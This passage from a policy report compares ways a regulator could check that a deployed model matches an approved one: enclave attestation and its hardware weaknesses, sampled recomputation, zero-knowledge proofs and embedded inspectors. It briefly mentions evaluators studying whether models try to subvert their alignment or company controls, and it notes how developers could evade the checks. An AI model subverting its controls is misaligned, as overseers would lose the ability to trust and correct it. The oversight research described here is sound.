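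Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the hardware, which has known weaknesses. Attackers can sometimes infer an enclave's secrets from its timing or power use, interfere with the enclave through the software that manages the machine, or feed the processor false information about where data sits in memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws, and the regulator can then reject attestations from machines without the fix.

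Physical attacks are a bigger problem for a regulator than for most users of enclaves. A cloud customer worries mainly about a stranger who gets brief access to a machine, but Heron's developer may own the machines and have months to work on them. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server's memory could use cheap equipment to extract the keys that sign attestations. A developer with one of those keys could sign false statements about Heron. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the steps on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can choose which statement to trust. But a flaw in any one type of hardware could then expose the weights and test questions.

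An attestation also covers only what the enclave loads. If the developer adds the system prompt or filters answers outside the enclave, it can change the prompt or the filter without affecting the signed statement. The regulator would have to require the developer to do both steps inside an enclave too.

### Repeating part of the calculation in an enclave

A large model does not have to fit inside one enclave if the regulator checks only samples of its work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer publishes a hash of the original weights and then runs the model on ordinary graphics chips. A model calculates in layers, each passing its results to the next. The system groups the layers into blocks, saves the numbers that pass between blocks, and sends hashes of those numbers to the client.

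The client later picks some blocks at random. An enclave on the developer's side loads only those layers and the saved numbers, and checks them against the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The developer must send its hashes before it learns which blocks the client will choose, so it cannot prepare honest records for those blocks alone.

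The same method works for fine-tuning if the developer also saves the weights at intervals during training. A regulator could use it to check whether the developer produced Heron's May version by training the March version as declared, which neither a hash nor a held copy can establish. The regulator would still have to judge whether the declared training data was safe.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights. Recording made answers 4% to 15% slower and fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower. Checking an answer took 6 to 27 seconds, and each answer required 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes of records. A service that gave a billion answers a day would produce around one to four petabytes of records daily, and probably more with a larger model. The developer would have to record only a sample of answers or delete most records within days.

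Small alterations are harder to catch. In one of the study's examples for training, a change to 10% of the weights affected a single block, so a client that checked half the blocks had only a 50% chance of finding it. An alteration is easier to find in a model in public use, because the altered block contributes to every answer. If Heron had ten blocks, the regulator would probably find the altered one by checking one random block per answer for a few dozen answers.

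The main technical weakness is that, with 16-bit numbers, rounding differences between the server and the enclave were so large that a developer could hide deliberate changes to an answer among them. The researchers doubt that a developer could calculate such changes fast enough while a user waited, but still recommend at least 32-bit numbers. Commercial services generally use 16 bits or fewer because this is cheaper. Heron's developer would therefore have to run the model at greater expense, or the regulator would have to accept a weaker check. The system also depends on the enclave being secure, and the study does not cover attacks on the hardware.

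### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers it used or requiring the regulator to trust a chip. The proof could establish, for example, that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer.

The software turns every step of the calculation into equations and combines them into a polynomial, a formula such as x² + 3x + 2 but with far more terms. A wrong step produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the check uses a random point from about 10<sup>76</sup> possibilities, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. Other parts of the method hide the weights and prevent the developer from changing the polynomial after learning the point.

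Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built an early system called ZKAudit (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024). The developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Someone else then proposes an audit, such as a search of the training data for a copyrighted picture. The developer runs the audit privately and publishes the result with a second proof.

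Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on a small recommendation system and on MobileNet v2, a program that classifies images. Proving one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the numbers. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. A copyright audit on about 1,000 pictures of flowers cost $108. The most expensive audit they tried required training the recommendation system twice and cost $8,456. Their proofs also reveal a model's architecture, which frontier developers often keep secret.

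MobileNet v2 has about 3.5 million weights, and Kimi K3 has 800,000 times as many. Newer systems can handle language models, but slowly. Jin and colleagues cite one that needs up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion weights, so a 400-token answer could take about four days. Nobody appears to have published proving times for models at frontier scale. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one token from a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 54 hours. Proofs could be much faster for models that use only some of their weights for each token, but they would still be far too slow for a public service.

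Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional audits that need both secrecy and certainty. For other purposes, enclaves or random checks may be good enough and require less computation. They also describe splitting the calculation among several organisations, which took about 22 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. This requires much less computation than a full proof, but the organisations must not collude. For Heron, a regulator could perhaps obtain a proof of a few disputed tokens on a smaller version of the model, but it could not routinely check the service this way.

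### Inspectors inside the company

Someone working at the developer's offices can check a hash with ordinary tools. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

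Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

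OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. At least two of the four have narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

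Neither Apollo's assignment nor Transluce's includes checking that the public receives the model that evaluators tested, though there is no technical reason to leave this out. The inspectors would need permission to read model files on live servers, a complete list of those servers, and records of which file each one had loaded. They could then choose servers at random and compare hashes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Heron's developer could claim that the public model is the one tested in March, and a resident inspector could check this every week.

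A hash comparison would also be easier to publish than most of what resident evaluators find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the missing evidence, but readers could not judge that evidence themselves. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a report that the weights on 30 servers had the right hash, so the developer would have little reason to censor it.

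Resident inspectors can also find problems that a copy from the day of approval would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that the company's monitoring and procedures can matter as much as the model. An inspector can ask to see how these work, while a custodian would have only the finished weights and the files deposited with them.

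However, the evaluators have much less authority than a bank supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the arrangement began that METR was too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A bank cannot dismiss a government examiner who finds something embarrassing. To get the same protection, Heron's inspectors would have to work for a regulator or under a law that the developer could not override.

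Even inspectors with legal authority could miss a substitution if the developer gave them an incomplete list of servers or changed the file after a check. Inspectors also add some risk of theft, because an attacker could take over their accounts or recruit one of them. A tool that only reports hashes would limit this risk.

### How the options compare

The table assumes that the developer complies, and treats each option separately, although a regulator could combine several of them.

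| Option | Checking the served model | Retesting the approved model | Preserving evidence | Keeping the service running | Added exposure to theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash only | Yes, if an inspector can confirm which file is in use | No | Can identify a surviving file but not replace a lost one | No | None |
| Hash and a sealed copy at the developer | Yes, if an inspector can confirm which file is in use | Yes, at the developer's site | Yes, unless the developer loses or withholds the copy | Only if someone else receives the copy when the developer fails | Slight, from one more offline copy |
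| Attestation | Yes, for each answer, if the hardware is secure | Only while the developer keeps the model | Signed records, but not the model | No | Slight, from flaws in the enclaves |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes in principle, but too slow for routine use on large models | Only while the developer keeps the model, and at great cost | Proofs, but not the model | No | None from the weights, though proofs may reveal the architecture |
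| Resident inspectors | Yes, if they can check live servers | Yes, while the developer keeps the model | Their own records, but not the model | No | Some, from more people with inside access |
| Copy held by a government custodian | Yes, by comparing answers or logs, though small changes may escape | Yes, without the developer's help | Yes, for each version deposited | Only with the full serving stack, enough computers and skilled staff | Highest, from a second complete copy outside the developer |
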